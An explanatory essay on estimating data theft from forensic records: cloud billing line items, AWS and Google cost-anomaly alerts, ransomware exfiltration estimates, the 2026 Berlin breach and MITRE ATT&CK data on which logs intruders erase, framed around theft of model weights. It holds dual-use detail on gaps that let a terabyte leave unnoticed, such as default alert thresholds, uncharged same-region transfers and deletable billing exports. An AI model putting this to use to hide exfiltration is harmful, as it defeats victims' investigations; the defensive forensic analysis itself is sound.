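Unusual traffic can remain unexplained. In May 2011, staff at LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, noticed an irregularity on a non-critical server. *LastPass alerts users about potential master password breach* (Vijayan, 2011) quotes the company's statement that it then found a smaller, matching irregularity at a database, which had sent more traffic than it received.

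LastPass used the amount of data transferred to work out what could have been taken. Dark Reading's *Users must change master passwords* quotes the company's conclusion that the transfer was large enough to include email addresses and scrambled master passwords, but far too small to include many users' encrypted password collections. The company made customers change their master passwords. Its chief executive then told PCWorld's *LastPass CEO Explains Possible Hack* that a breach was highly unlikely and that the first response may have been "too alarmist". The measurement put an upper limit on what could have been stolen, but didn't show that anything had been. Similarly, if a storage system sent only 60 GB to a suspect host over a given period, the host can't have obtained a full terabyte from it in that time.

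Anthem, a US health insurer, detected an attack through an unauthorised database query. A database administrator found the query running under their own account on 27 January 2015, stopped it and alerted the security team, according to a company memo quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Anthem (2015) told Hawaii's consumer protection office that the attacker had used valid administrator credentials and that the queries dated back to 10 December.

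The attacker had entered Anthem's network much earlier, on 18 February 2014, when an employee of a subsidiary opened a malicious email, according to the *Regulatory Settlement Agreement* (2016) between the company and US state insurance regulators. The attacker then used at least 50 accounts and 90 systems, and took the records of about 78.8 million people from a data warehouse, a large central database.

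The administrator suspected the query because they knew they hadn't started it. Checking activity against a job schedule applies the same test to many hosts at once. At Anthem, though, the discovery came 48 days after the queries began and depended on the account's owner looking while one was running.

The best-known recent example involved malicious code, not stolen data. In March 2024, the software developer Andres Freund discovered that someone had hidden a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux distributions. The backdoor could affect the SSH server. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) describes logins that used a lot of processor time and errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 seconds without it.

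While trying to make a machine as quiet as possible for some small speed tests, Freund saw that the SSH server was using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately, and then examined what the server was doing. Freund gave this account in a comment as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, correcting the common claim that Freund had noticed slow logins.

The backdoor also made the delay harder to reproduce. When Freund first started the SSH server by hand, outside systemd, the slowdown disappeared. Ordinary monitoring would probably have missed the slowdown. If the extra half-second was all processor time, 100 logins an hour would add about 51 seconds, or 1.4% of one core. That is easy to see on a quiet test machine but not in the hourly average of a busy server.

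## Cloud bills as evidence of data leaving

In August 1986, the accounts for a computer at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California were off by 75 cents. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who helped run the laboratory's computers, looked for the cause. He explained in *The Cuckoo's Egg*, a 1989 C-SPAN television interview, that a $10,000 error would have been a simple mistake, but 75 cents was a harder problem and worth exploring.

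*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how an intruder's use of a little computer time showed up as an accounting error. Somebody had added an account without a billing address, so the accounting program couldn't balance its books. Staff removed the account, then detected someone with a system manager's powers trying to modify the accounting records. When Stoll called the FBI, an agent asked how much money the laboratory had lost and, on hearing the answer, said "Go away kid." Over the next ten months, Stoll's team watched the intruder attack about 450 computers, mostly at military sites and defence contractors, and get into more than 30. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* reported that in March 1989 a West German official announced three arrests over the alleged sale of military passwords and codes to the Soviet Union.

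The laboratory's accounting program ran on the computer that the intruder controlled, and the intruder switched off accounting on other machines whenever possible. But one route to Berkeley went through a defence contractor in Virginia, whose modems the intruder used to dial other computers. The contractor's telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls across the United States. Stoll matched these bills with logs at other sites, found more dates and targets, and learned that the attacks had begun many months before anyone at Berkeley noticed.

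A cloud bill resembles those telephone bills, because the provider's meter is on equipment that the customer doesn't run.

### From the meter to the invoice

The provider counts the bytes that a customer's storage and virtual machines send, sorts them by type of transfer, and adds them up over an hour or a longer period. It then applies a price to each total and, at the end of the month, issues an invoice. Customers can see some of these figures well before the invoice arrives:

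| Record | Detail | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer | Hourly, and by resource | Up to 24 hours after the usage |
| AWS Cost and Usage Report | Hourly, daily or monthly, as the customer chooses | Updated one to three times a day |
| Google Cloud billing export | By resource, in the detailed version | At regular intervals, with no guaranteed delay |
| AWS monthly bill | Monthly totals, without resources | Final after the month ends |

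Figures for the current month are estimates. AWS explains that different services report their usage at different times, so the figure for a particular hour may change after it first appears. A copy of the report made the morning after a theft might contain only part of the transfer. According to AWS's *Viewing your finalized report*, a line is final once its invoice column contains an invoice number.

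### What a line identifies

AWS's *Line item details* describes the columns in the Cost and Usage Report, including the account that used the service, the operation, the usage type, the amount, and the start and end times in UTC. The usage type also gives the region. For example, USE2-DataTransfer-Out-Bytes means data sent from Ohio to the internet, and without the USE2 prefix, the code means data sent from Northern Virginia. CloudFront, Amazon's service for delivering websites and files, uses similar codes, so an examiner also has to check the product column.

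Another column identifies the resource, such as a storage bucket, but it is optional and AWS says it is blank for data transfers. An investigator who finds it empty should ask for the separate usage report for Amazon's S3 storage. AWS's *Understand Amazon S3 data transfer costs by classifying requests with Amazon Athena* explains that this report totals transfers by bucket and hour but can't show who requested which file.

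S3's server access logs can fill that gap. They have one record per request, with the file's name, the time, the requester, the remote address and the bytes sent. The customer has to turn them on, and an intruder with enough rights in the account can turn them off or delete them. But if the surviving access records for one hour add up to 3 GB and the usage report shows 450 GB for the same hour and bucket, most of the records are missing. A small difference is weak evidence of tampering, because AWS also bills for data already in transit when someone cancels a download.

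Google Cloud's *Structure of FOCUS data export* lists similar fields: the billing account, project, resource, region, quantity, start and end of the charge period, and a code for the item priced. The export also records when Google added each batch of lines, which helps an examiner tell a late record from a missing one.

### The one-terabyte example on a bill

Suppose the weights go straight from an S3 bucket to the internet, starting at 22:00 on a Monday in December. The bill's hourly lines should show 450, 450 and 100 GB, the same split as in SRUM. For a company in California, 22:00 on Monday is 06:00 on Tuesday in UTC, so a daily report would put the whole terabyte under Tuesday.

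Copying a terabyte out at $0.09 per GB costs $90. That has long been AWS's list rate for the first 10 TB a month from its main US regions, but prices change and heavy users pay less. At $0.05 per GB, the copy would cost $50. If AWS counts a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes, the terabyte is 931 GB and costs about $84 at the higher rate. The billing report has a column for the rate, so an examiner can check what the customer paid.

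Large AI developers can spend billions of dollars a year on cloud computing. A company that spends $1 billion a year averages about $2.7 million a day. A $90 charge is 1/30,000 of that daily average, so nobody would notice it in a monthly total.

A theft can be much easier to see in the number of bytes sent than in the total bill, because most of an AI company's cloud spending goes on computing, not on sending data out. If the account that holds the weights normally sends 5 GB a day to the internet, a theft of 1,000 GB would add 200 days' worth in one night. If the bucket has never sent anything to the internet, the examiner doesn't need a baseline, because any line item for internet transfer needs an explanation.

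The company-wide total is less useful. A service that answers 500 million requests a day with 4 KB of text each sends out 2 TB, so the theft of a terabyte would raise that day's traffic by half. If the company also delivers images or video, the increase could fall within normal variation. An examiner should therefore start with the bucket or the account.

### Transfers with no internet charge

Data can leave a bucket, and even the company's control, without an internet transfer charge. But AWS still has usage codes for these transfers, and the bytes can appear in the usage report even when the cost is zero.

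| Route out of the bucket | Charge for the transfer | Code to look for |
|---|---|---|
| To a virtual machine in the same region | None | C3DataTransfer-Out-Bytes |
| To other AWS resources in the same region | None | DataTransfer-Regional-Bytes |
| To CloudFront | None for this stage | CloudFront-Out-Bytes |
| To another region | A charge for traffic between regions | AWS-Out-Bytes |
| Over Direct Connect, a private link to the customer's own network | Billed separately from internet traffic | DataXfer-Out |

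AWS notes that the exemption within a region applies even to transfers between different accounts. This is the hardest case for an investigator who has only the bill, because a copy to an outsider's account in the same region would add to the same kind of line item as routine model loading. The investigator again has to compare the total with the schedule of authorised loads.

If the data later goes from the outsider's account to the internet, the charge appears on the outsider's bill. The victim can't see that bill, but the provider has both accounts' usage records and may be able to match them if a court orders it to.

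Some internal traffic appears twice on the bill. AWS's *Understanding data transfer charges* explains that a transfer between availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres within a region, produces two lines for each resource measured. As with VPN traffic in SRUM, an examiner shouldn't add them together. A transfer between regions also produces two lines, one at each end, and only the outgoing line has a charge.

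Fee waivers have made cost a less reliable sign that data has left. Since early 2024, Google, AWS and Microsoft have offered to waive charges for transferring data out when customers move to another provider. The European Union's Data Act bans charges for switching providers from 12 January 2027. A waiver changes only the price, so the number of bytes transferred should remain on record. The greater difficulty is that an approved move may involve hundreds of terabytes, and the theft of one more terabyte in the same week would be hard to detect by volume.

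### What a customer's administrator can still change

An intruder with administrator rights over the customer's cloud account can turn off its flow logs but can't alter the provider's billing meter. They can still interfere with the customer's copies of the billing data and with the alerts based on it.

AWS delivers the Cost and Usage Report to a bucket that the customer owns, where an administrator can delete it. A customer can also choose to have each update overwrite the last. The evidence can survive both for a while, because each update contains all the data for the month so far. If an intruder deletes Tuesday's file, Wednesday's should include Monday night's transfer again. Later updates no longer restore the data once the month closes and AWS starts a new report without it, or if the intruder cancels the report. An investigator should therefore save a copy before the end of the month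 and another once the figures are final.

Google's standard billing export is easier to damage permanently. Google Cloud's *Understand the Cloud Billing data tables in BigQuery* warns that Google can't restore deleted records to the export, and that data may be missing for any period when the customer had the export switched off. Changing a project's labels after a theft has less effect, because the new labels appear only in later records.

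A company that has never used the export may still be able to get the data after a theft. If it stores the export in one of Google's multi-region locations (EU or US), Google fills in the records from the start of the previous month. Turning the export on on 23 September, for example, produces data from 1 August, although the older records can take up to five days to appear. Google is also previewing a version of the export that it stores in an immutable dataset for two years. The dataset belongs to one of the customer's projects, so an investigator should check whether someone could remove it by deleting the project.

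Investigators can also check a damaged export against the monthly bill. AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data* notes that the billing data groups transfer costs under a single heading and that rounding can cause small differences from Cost Explorer. If the bill includes 41 TB of internet traffic and the exported lines add up to 40 TB, rounding isn't a plausible explanation for the 1 TB difference.

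### Automatic alerts for unusual costs

Cloud providers have tools that look for unexpected spending. AWS estimates a customer's normal spending, allowing for growth and weekly or monthly patterns, and compares this with the actual cost after discounts. Since November 2025 it has compared the latest 24 hours with the same period on earlier days, according to AWS (2025). Previously it compared an unfinished calendar day with full days, which delayed detection.

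The check runs about three times a day, but AWS says an anomaly can take up to 24 hours to detect because the cost data arrives late. An alert would probably come after the one-terabyte copy had finished. AWS also needs ten days of history before it can detect anomalies in a service the customer has just started using.

The alert threshold is a bigger obstacle. AWS's *New Cost Explorer users now get Cost Anomaly Detection by default* (2023) describes the default setting, which emails the customer only if the unexpected cost is both above $100 and more than 40% of expected spending on that service. A $90 copy would not trigger an alert. Copying a 2 TB model would cost $180, which would trigger one only if expected spending was below $450. If a company normally spends $10,000 on storage over the period, the unexpected cost would have to exceed $4,000, the charge for about 44 TB at $0.09 per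 GB.

Customers can lower the threshold or monitor one account separately, which would help if the weights were stored in their own account. An administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, can also raise the threshold or delete the monitor, which would stop the warning without changing the usage record. Copying data to another account in the same region has no transfer charge, so no cost threshold would catch it, but an alert based on bytes transferred could.

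Google also compares current costs with past spending and sets the threshold automatically from the customer's usage. According to Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies*, only billing administrators can change the threshold, and they get an email about each anomaly by default. Google calculates the cost before applying promotional credits, so a credit shouldn't hide a transfer.

In July 2026 Google added a faster check that doesn't wait for final costs. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) lists four services the check covers: the Gemini API, Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run Functions. Cloud storage isn't among them, so the check probably wouldn't detect weights leaving a storage bucket.

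### Cases in which a bill exposed an intruder

Published accounts of intruders caught through cloud bills mostly concern stolen computing time, often for mining cryptocurrency. There appears to be no well-documented case in which a cloud bill was the first sign of data theft. Price differences may explain much of this, since an intruder who runs servers that cost $50 an hour adds $36,000 to the bill in 30 days, while copying out a terabyte adds about $90 once.

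The Berkeley case also began with stolen computing time, and Stoll discovered the espionage only by watching what the intruder did next. The Virginia contractor's telephone bills had listed the calls, but they became useful only after investigators traced the intruder to the contractor's modems. A cloud usage report can be similarly useful to an investigator who already suspects that data left a particular bucket on a particular night.

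## How ransomware investigators estimate what was stolen

Ransomware investigators rarely have to discover a data theft themselves, because the criminals announce it. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Many groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. This tactic, called *double extortion*, puts pressure even on victims who can restore everything from backups. Some attackers rely on the theft alone. The group that broke into Berlin's state network in August 2026 encrypted nothing, according to *Berliner Cyberangriff* (Dalg, 2026).

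The victim still needs its own estimate of what was stolen, often quickly. EU data protection law normally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator. The report should include, where possible, the approximate number of people and records affected, though details can follow later. Berlin's transport company, BVG, missed the 72-hour deadline. It had enough information by 25 April 2025 at the latest but reported the breach on 30 April, according to the city's data protection commissioner (BlnBDI (2026)).

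Insurers need an estimate to judge what notifying people and settling claims will cost, and the people affected need to know whether to watch their bank accounts. Investigators can't meet these needs with a byte count alone, because a one-megabyte spreadsheet can list thousands of people while a terabyte of maps may contain no names. They can use the count to judge roughly how much material they still have to identify.

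### Tracing the files and the transfer program

Investigators usually start with the *staging host*, the computer where the intruder collected files before sending them out. It may have received far more data than usual from internal file servers and then sent a similar amount to the internet. If the intruder sent files directly from several servers, investigators have to examine each server separately.

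Investigators then list the archives that the intruder created and deleted there. On Windows, the change journal may show the archives' names and when they were created and deleted, and the master file table may show their sizes. Intruders often split a large archive into numbered parts, which helps investigators when records are incomplete. If parts 1 to 12 and part 14 appear, part 13 almost certainly existed too.

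The program that sent the archives can leave traces of its own:

| Program | What an examiner may find | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rclone, which copies files to cloud storage | A settings file with the storage service and account | The files sent, unless the intruder turned on a log |
| WinSCP, which copies files to remote servers | Saved connections, and identity keys of servers it has contacted | The files and amounts sent, unless logging was on |
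| FileZilla, which does a similar job | Saved and recent servers, and a queue of unfinished transfers | Completed transfers |
| MEGAsync, the desktop program for the storage service MEGA | Logs and a database of synchronised folders | Uploads through a web browser |

A surviving Rclone command can be more informative than Rclone's settings file because it can show which files the attacker chose to exclude. If the command excludes videos and files more than three years old, for example, investigators can apply the same filters to a backup of the file server and add up what remains. This estimate doesn't depend on network records.

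If the settings identify a storage account, the victim can ask the provider to preserve it. The provider may know exactly which files arrived, but it often needs a legal order before it can disclose anything.

### Turning bytes sent into files stolen

Investigators next total the outgoing bytes for each destination, using flow records and, on a workstation, SRUM. Large storage services use many addresses, so one upload can look like a dozen smaller ones until someone groups them. The total then needs several corrections:

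files stolen = [(bytes sent − normal traffic) ÷ (1 + overhead) − bytes sent twice] ÷ compression ratio

The compression ratio is the archive's size divided by the size of the original files. Text and databases shrink a lot, but photographs and modern office documents are already compressed, so they shrink little. Investigators can estimate the ratio by compressing similar files from a backup with the same program.

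Repeated transfers are harder to correct for. Rclone normally skips a file that is already at the destination, so running the same command twice may add little traffic. But if the upload of a large archive fails halfway, Rclone restarts it from the beginning, and the first half appears twice in the network records.

In an invented example, an engineering firm has a 100 Mb/s internet connection. An intruder packs files on its file server, sends them on Friday and Saturday nights between 20:00 and 06:00 to an address that normally receives nothing from the firm, and clears the event logs. The router's flow records show 412 GB sent to that address on Friday night and 206 GB on Saturday night.

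A leftover log shows that the transfer of a 90 GB archive failed on Friday and started again, but not how far the first attempt got. In tests on a backup, similar files compress to 75% of their original size on average, ranging from 60% to 90% depending on the folder.

| | Lower bound | Best estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | 618 GB | 618 GB | 618 GB |
| After removing 3% overhead | 600 GB | 600 GB | 600 GB |
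| Sent twice | 90 GB | 45 GB | 0 |
| Archive data received | 510 GB | 555 GB | 600 GB |
| Compression ratio | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Files stolen | 567 GB | 740 GB | 1,000 GB |

The byte count is exact, but compression causes most of the uncertainty in the estimate. A list of the files in the archives would remove nearly all of that uncertainty.

Suppose the collector lost Saturday's flow records. The lower bound then uses Friday's traffic alone and falls to 344 GB. For the upper bound, the investigator must assume the connection was full for ten hours on Saturday, which would allow another 450 GB including overhead. The formula then gives almost 1,400 GB. If the intruder's account could read only 1,100 GB of files, the upper bound is 1,100 GB instead.

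The range has grown from 433 GB to 756 GB, and any estimate within it would be mostly a guess about how much was sent on Saturday. If another record, such as the master file table, still lists 200 GB of archives created that day, the investigator can restore the original estimate, assuming the intruder sent everything they packed.

The duration of an intrusion also limits how much data could have been stolen. The DFIR Report's *Exfiltrate Data*, a collection of cases, includes a December 2022 intrusion in which criminals stole data and deployed the Trigona ransomware in about three hours. A 1 Gb/s connection can carry at most 1.35 TB in three hours.

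### Checking the attackers' claims

Ransomware groups have a reason to exaggerate how much they took, but they also have to convince the victim that they have stolen data, so they may supply sample files or a full list of file names. Investigators can match the samples to backup copies to learn which server and folder they came from. If a sample comes from a server outside the estimate, the estimate is too narrow. But a genuine sample doesn't confirm the claimed volume, and it could come from an older breach.

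The volume a group claims to have stolen can also be ambiguous, because the group may count the compressed archives or the unpacked files, and may use decimal or binary units. In the invented example, a claim of 800 GB would be plausible, but a claim of 3 TB would mean that the group was exaggerating or that investigators had missed another source.

The ransomware group Rhysida attacked the British Library in October 2023. The library's review of the incident, published in 2024, reported that 440 GB of traffic left its network early on 28 October and that the attackers took about 600 GB of files in all. Compression or transfers at other times could account for the difference. Investigators could have estimated the right order of magnitude from the traffic alone.

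### Berlin's state network, August 2026

Rhysida also claimed the attack on Berlin, which affected the city's departments for urban development and for transport and the environment. On 19 August, *Hackerangriff in Berlin* (Prößer, 2026) reported the first assessment under a headline that no sensitive data had been taken. Officials had mentioned only freely available map data, but a week later *Sensible Daten bei Cyberangriff womöglich doch betroffen* (2026) reported that sensitive data might be involved after all.

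By the end of August, forensic investigators had found further outflows of data, which the city dated to between 7 and 12 August without giving a volume. According to The Hacker News' *Berlin Refuses to Pay Hackers Who Stole Data* (2026), only the attackers gave an itemised account. They claimed 5.79 TB, about 1.44 million files and personal information on 12,076 people, but the eleven categories of file they listed covered only about a quarter of the total.

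Reports differ on when the intrusion was noticed. DW's *Cyberattack in Berlin* (2026) says the intruders went undetected from 7 to 14 August, but The Hacker News says the transport department reported an outflow of data on 7 August. The discrepancy may come from confusing the day the data began to leave with the day somebody found out.

Sending 5.79 TB over six full days takes an average of about 89 Mb/s. With complete flow records for those days, investigators could have checked the attackers' figure before the attackers published anything, though the records would not have shown which files the attackers had. If the city made this comparison, it doesn't seem to have published the result.

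*Cyberattack on the national network* (2026), on Berlin's website, explains that the group offered the data for auction with a minimum bid of 30 bitcoins, about €2 million. Berlin refused to pay, and the deadline passed on Friday 4 September. Until that afternoon the Senate, the city's government, had put the theft at no more than 215,000 records, according to *Berlin Breach Turns 21*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin. Officials had the attackers' index before then, but the post quotes Florian Hauer, the state secretary for digitalisation, as telling a committee that they had known for certain what was stolen only since 15:35 that Friday.

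The attackers' publication thus became the main evidence of what they had taken. Forensic experts began examining it around the clock, according to *Published Data* (2026), another page on the city's site. In the city parliament on 7 September, the Green member Stefan Ziller complained that figures on the victims and the data had so far come mainly from the criminals. *Wortprotokoll DiDat 19/77* (2026), the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's transcript, also records Hauer explaining that securing the network and measuring the damage were largely separate tasks. Experts had examined the most critical systems first, focusing on those for the coming election, and were still extending their forensic work to the rest.

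Even the size of the published collection can be uncertain. Atug (2026), in *Überblick Land Berlin Cybersicherheitsvorfall*, compares the 5.79 TB and 1,439,893 files that the attackers claimed with the 5.26 TB and 1,212,898 files on the dark web. The difference in size may only reflect different units, since 5.79 decimal terabytes equal about 5.27 binary ones. The file counts still differ by 226,995, perhaps because the attackers held some files back or counted differently. DW's figure of 1.4 million published files seems to come from the attackers' claim.

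The review has still not produced an official count of the people affected. The Senate Chancellery told reporters it could not record the numbers systematically, according to Tagesspiegel's *Senat kann Ausmaß des Datenlecks nicht beziffern*. The newspaper analyzed the files itself and found more than 540,000 people, about 45 times as many as the attackers had listed. It linked more than 157,000 of them to a date of birth, nearly 14,000 to a personal bank account number and at least 1,000 to sensitive health information. Tagesspiegel treats all these figures as minimums.

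The attackers' claim was close on the amount of data stolen but far too low on the number of people affected. The attackers had little reason to count carefully once the list was alarming enough. An investigator who accepted the whole claim because its byte count was accurate would have badly underestimated the harm.

After a separate intrusion, Berlin's justice department estimated what was stolen from what the compromised computer could access. In an official answer published by the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, it said the evidence so far limited the theft to one employee's workstation. Files on criminal cases and prisoners were probably safe because that computer had no access to them. This method gives an upper bound without traffic records, but the bound fails if the intruder used stolen credentials to reach another machine.

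### How often investigators confirm a theft

Published estimates of how often ransomware attackers steal data vary widely. *State of Ransomware 2025*, by the security company Sophos, surveyed 3,400 IT and security managers whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year. Of those whose data had been encrypted, 28% said the attackers had also stolen data. Arctic Wolf, which investigates attacks for clients, reported data theft in 96% of the ransomware cases in its 2025 threat report.

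The two companies counted different things. Organisations that hire outside investigators have probably suffered more serious attacks, and those investigators look for signs of theft. A manager answering a survey may say that no data was stolen because an investigation ruled theft out, because nobody investigated, or because the records were missing. Neither headline percentage separates these cases, so a survey that asked about each one would be more useful.

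The phrase "no evidence of exfiltration" in a company's statement is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an intruder was in a network for 30 days, and investigators find nothing unusual in the router's flow records, which cover only 25 of those days. The company's statement would be true, even though a 100 Mb/s connection could have carried 5.4 TB over the five missing days, nearly as much as Rhysida claimed to have stolen from Berlin.

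A careful report states the period and routes the records covered and the smallest transfer they would have revealed. "No transfer above 20 GB to an unfamiliar address between 3 and 28 August" is more informative than "no evidence".

### When nobody sends a ransom note

Most of this procedure also works for espionage cases. A spy who collects files on one computer and packs them before sending them can leave the same kinds of archives, program traces and byte totals as a ransomware group. Investigators correct for compression in the same way.

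Investigators have no file list, samples or claimed volume from the attackers to compare with their own evidence, and often no reason to look until months later. Some get a substitute when police seize the server that received the data or an intelligence agency warns the victim, but they can't count on it.

Spies can also work more slowly than ransomware groups, which often hurry because each extra day brings a risk of discovery before they can make their demand. If the intruder in the invented example spread the 555 GB of archives over 90 days, the transfers would average only about 6 GB a day, and some records would expire before the last archive left.

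Before the attackers published anything, forensic work in Berlin had shown that the theft was wider than officials first thought, but it had not established what was taken. If the attackers had been spies, they would not have published an index on 28 August or released files for download on 4 September, and the official figure might still be at most 215,000 records.

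## What attackers know about these records and have tried to erase

A spy has more reason than a ransomware group to remove the evidence of a theft. Some of the records described so far may survive only because intruders don't know about them. Published accounts of real attacks give some idea of which records intruders try to erase. MITRE collects many of them in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that names the groups, programs and campaigns that have used each one.

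### Which records attackers have destroyed

In April 2026, MITRE split the catalogue's broad Defense Evasion category into Stealth and Defense Impairment (Positive Technologies, *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, 2026). Stealth covers blending in with normal activity while security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment covers disrupting those tools, including by altering or deleting logs.

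MITRE lists the removal of traces as *Indicator Removal*, in its Stealth category. The entry now describes a selective clean-up, in which an intruder may remove the records that look odd and leave enough of the rest for the system to seem normal. MITRE now puts clearing Windows event logs under *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026). It puts deleting shadow copies under *Inhibit System Recovery*, which is in the Impact category because the usual aim is to stop the victim from restoring files.

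The number of examples under each entry gives a rough ranking:

| Record | Examples | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow copies and other recovery features | 56 | Mostly ransomware and programs that destroy data |
| Windows event logs | 43 | Ransomware, spies and general-purpose attack tools |
| Command histories | 14 | About nine histories of typed commands, plus other logs and traces |
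| Prefetch files | None among 33 general examples of removing traces | MITRE mentions them there only as something to monitor |
| SRUM and Amcache | None among the same 33 | MITRE doesn't mention them there |

These figures count attackers and tools rather than attacks, so the ransomware LockBit 3.0 counts once, however many victims it had. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 174 groups, 821 programs and 56 campaigns in the April release of the part of the catalogue that covers company networks, so the 43 examples of clearing event logs are about 4% of the total.

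Investigators see attackers tamper with logs far more often than MITRE's numbers suggest. Sophos (2023) found logs missing in nearly 42% of the attacks it analysed from January 2022 to mid-2023. Attackers had disabled or wiped the logs in 82% of those cases, or about a third of all the attacks. MITRE's numbers are therefore much better evidence that attackers have destroyed a kind of record than of how often they do it.

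Shadow copies lead the ranking because of ransomware. The nine names listed under both shadow copies and event logs are all ransomware or data-wiping programs. The state-linked groups that have cleared event logs, such as Russia's APT28 and China's APT41 and Volt Typhoon, don't appear among the 56 examples for recovery features. A spy who wants to go unnoticed has little reason to disable recovery. The spyware InvisiMole is an exception, as it can remove all of a machine's restore points. Still, an investigator of a covert data theft has a better chance of finding snapshots than you would expect from the raw count.

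Command histories are lists of what a user has typed, which Linux and Windows save so that people can repeat earlier commands. MITRE names APT41, the North Korean group APT38 and a ransomware program called The Gentlemen among those that have deleted them. The Gentlemen deleted the PowerShell history of every user on the machine. Some of MITRE's 14 examples involve other evidence, such as the records of mailbox exports that Magic Hound removed from email servers. APT38 has also stopped a history from being recorded, according to MITRE's *Prevent Command History Logging* (2026).

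In the 33 general examples, attackers don't appear to delete Prefetch files as often as command histories, even though investigators have used Prefetch for much longer than SRUM. This is weak evidence, because Prefetch files are ordinary files on the disk and MITRE may list such cases under its separate entry for deleting files. Some descriptions are also too vague to classify. For example, Volt Typhoon has selectively cleared event logs, system logs and "other technical artifacts", which could include SRUM or Amcache.

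About a third of the general examples involve changes to the Windows registry, often to remove entries the malware itself had made, and three involve browser history. Programmers can easily list the registry entries their own malware creates, but they need a different kind of knowledge to list what Windows has recorded about the malware, in Amcache or SRUM for example.

### Deletions that left evidence

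Slides from a 2025 talk at the security conference Hack.lu describe a deleted file called jvX7H.png. It was a copy of the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles sign-ins and can hold passwords, saved with an image file's extension. The change journal still contained the file's name. An investigator with only the journal would see what looked like a deleted image with a random name, which is suspicious, but couldn't tell what the file contained.

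The same slides discuss a tool that deletes many kinds of trace at once, and present SRUM as a way to detect it. SRUM records which programs ran, so it may contain a row for the tool itself. The slides also cover deleting the change journal, so investigators are clearly not the only people who know about that record.

In other cases, a record survived on a device where few people would look for one. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck Poland's energy sector and deleted shadow copies on Windows machines, according to MITRE. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that analysts in the laboratory recovered a small database from the storage of a wind farm's mobile-network router. The database listed selected events, including logins to the router's administration page and over SSH. The analysts still couldn't determine how the attacker had obtained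 the router's password, or whether the attacker had exploited a flaw instead.

The database survived even though the attacker had been inside that router and could reach it. The attacker may not have known about it, or may not have cared, since attackers who intend to destroy equipment or data expect the victim to notice.

An intrusion at a Ukrainian grain company shows the value of keeping a copy of records elsewhere. ESET's *MythicRatatoskr* (2026) reconstructs how a group called UAC-0099 got in on 16 July 2025 and later handed its access to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, which wiped data across the company's computers on 17 September. The timeline comes from data collected by ESET's security software and is precise to the minute. It places a malicious scheduled task at 06:59 on the first day and the arrival of a new backdoor at 09:28 on the second.

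ESET's overview of the intrusion describes wiped data rather than cleared logs, so the case shows what an off-host record can preserve, not how log tampering can expose an intruder. The wiping came 63 days after the break-in. By then, a SRUM database that keeps 30 days of records would already have lost the first month, even if nobody had touched it.

According to The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion* (2026), the researchers couldn't tell which of the two groups had operated the backdoor. Nobody has disclosed the extent of the damage, so outsiders can't judge how much local evidence the wiping destroyed.

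MITRE also describes smaller signs of deletion. When an intruder removes the Security log, Windows may continue to write events to the file until the next restart. MITRE advises defenders to look for sessions with a missing or wiped command history, because a user who was signed in for two hours should normally have left one. PowerShell keeps one history for the current session and another in a file, and clearing the session's history leaves the file intact.

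Stopping a service can leave a gap in the records it creates. MITRE notes that the criminal group Scattered Spider has stopped the Windows service that makes shadow copies. If a machine made a shadow copy every day until 16 August and none afterwards, the investigator has a date to examine, though a full disk or a changed setting could produce the same gap.

### Why so few reports mention the obscure records

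The simplest explanation is that most attackers don't bother to erase these records. This is convincing for ransomware groups, whose many attacks investigators have studied closely. These groups announce themselves with a ransom note, so they gain little by hiding which program sent the data.

It is much less convincing for state groups, because published cases are mostly those in which somebody noticed something. Suppose 10% of intruders erase SRUM, Amcache and similar records. Suppose also that victims discover and publish half of all other intrusions, but only 5% of those by these careful intruders. Out of 1,000 intrusions, the published cases would then be:

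900 × 0.5 = 450 ordinary cases

100 × 0.05 = 5 careful cases

In this invented example, a reader of those 455 reports would conclude that about 1% of intruders erase the obscure records, when the true figure is 10%. Any large difference in discovery rates has the same effect. The published figure could be lower still, because investigators may not recognise the erasure. For example, Prefetch is normally off on Windows Server, so an empty Prefetch folder there would not look suspicious.

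Some intruders are caught after months undetected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) gives the median time from entry to detection as 14 days across its 2025 investigations, but 122 days for espionage. The espionage figure covers only intruders who were found, so it can't show how many were never found or how they removed their traces.

Waiting also helps an intruder because records can expire before anyone looks for them. Sims, summarising a 2026 Sophos report in *Security Matters*, writes that cases of logs missing because of short retention had doubled in a year. The main cause was firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, or in some cases 24 hours. The time since the theft matters to an investigator, not the time since the break-in, and a spy may copy the data long after breaking in.

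Some intruders may also know about an obscure record and decide to leave it alone. A SRUM row that shows a familiar program sending a moderate amount of data may attract less attention than an empty database would. According to MITRE, the Russian group APT29 temporarily replaced legitimate utilities with its own programs during the SolarWinds espionage campaign, ran them, and then put the originals back. A Prefetch file might then show only one more run of the legitimate utility. APT29 would have had no need to delete that file, and an investigator could easily conclude from it that the real utility had run.

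Obscurity therefore helps protect these records from hurried criminals, but published cases can't show that it works against the groups most likely to steal model weights. A fairer sample would come from intrusions that victims learned about from outside, for instance because police seized the server that received the data, since discovery then doesn't depend on what the intruder left behind. If investigators reported the state of SRUM, Amcache, Prefetch and the change journal in each of these cases, including when nothing was missing, others could estimate how often skilled intruders erase them.

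### What each extra record costs the attacker

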